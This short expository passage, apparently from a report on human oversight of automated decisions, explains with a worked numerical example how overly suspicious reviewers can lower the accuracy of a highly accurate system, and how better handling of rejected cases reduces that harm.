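They also warn that people may become too suspicious, which is especially harmful when the system is very accurate. The organisation can reduce that harm by getting more of the rejected cases right. If a system is 99% accurate and the first reviewer gets 60% of redone cases right, she has to be 66 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If a second reviewer raised accuracy on the redone cases to 95%, that ratio would fall to about five.
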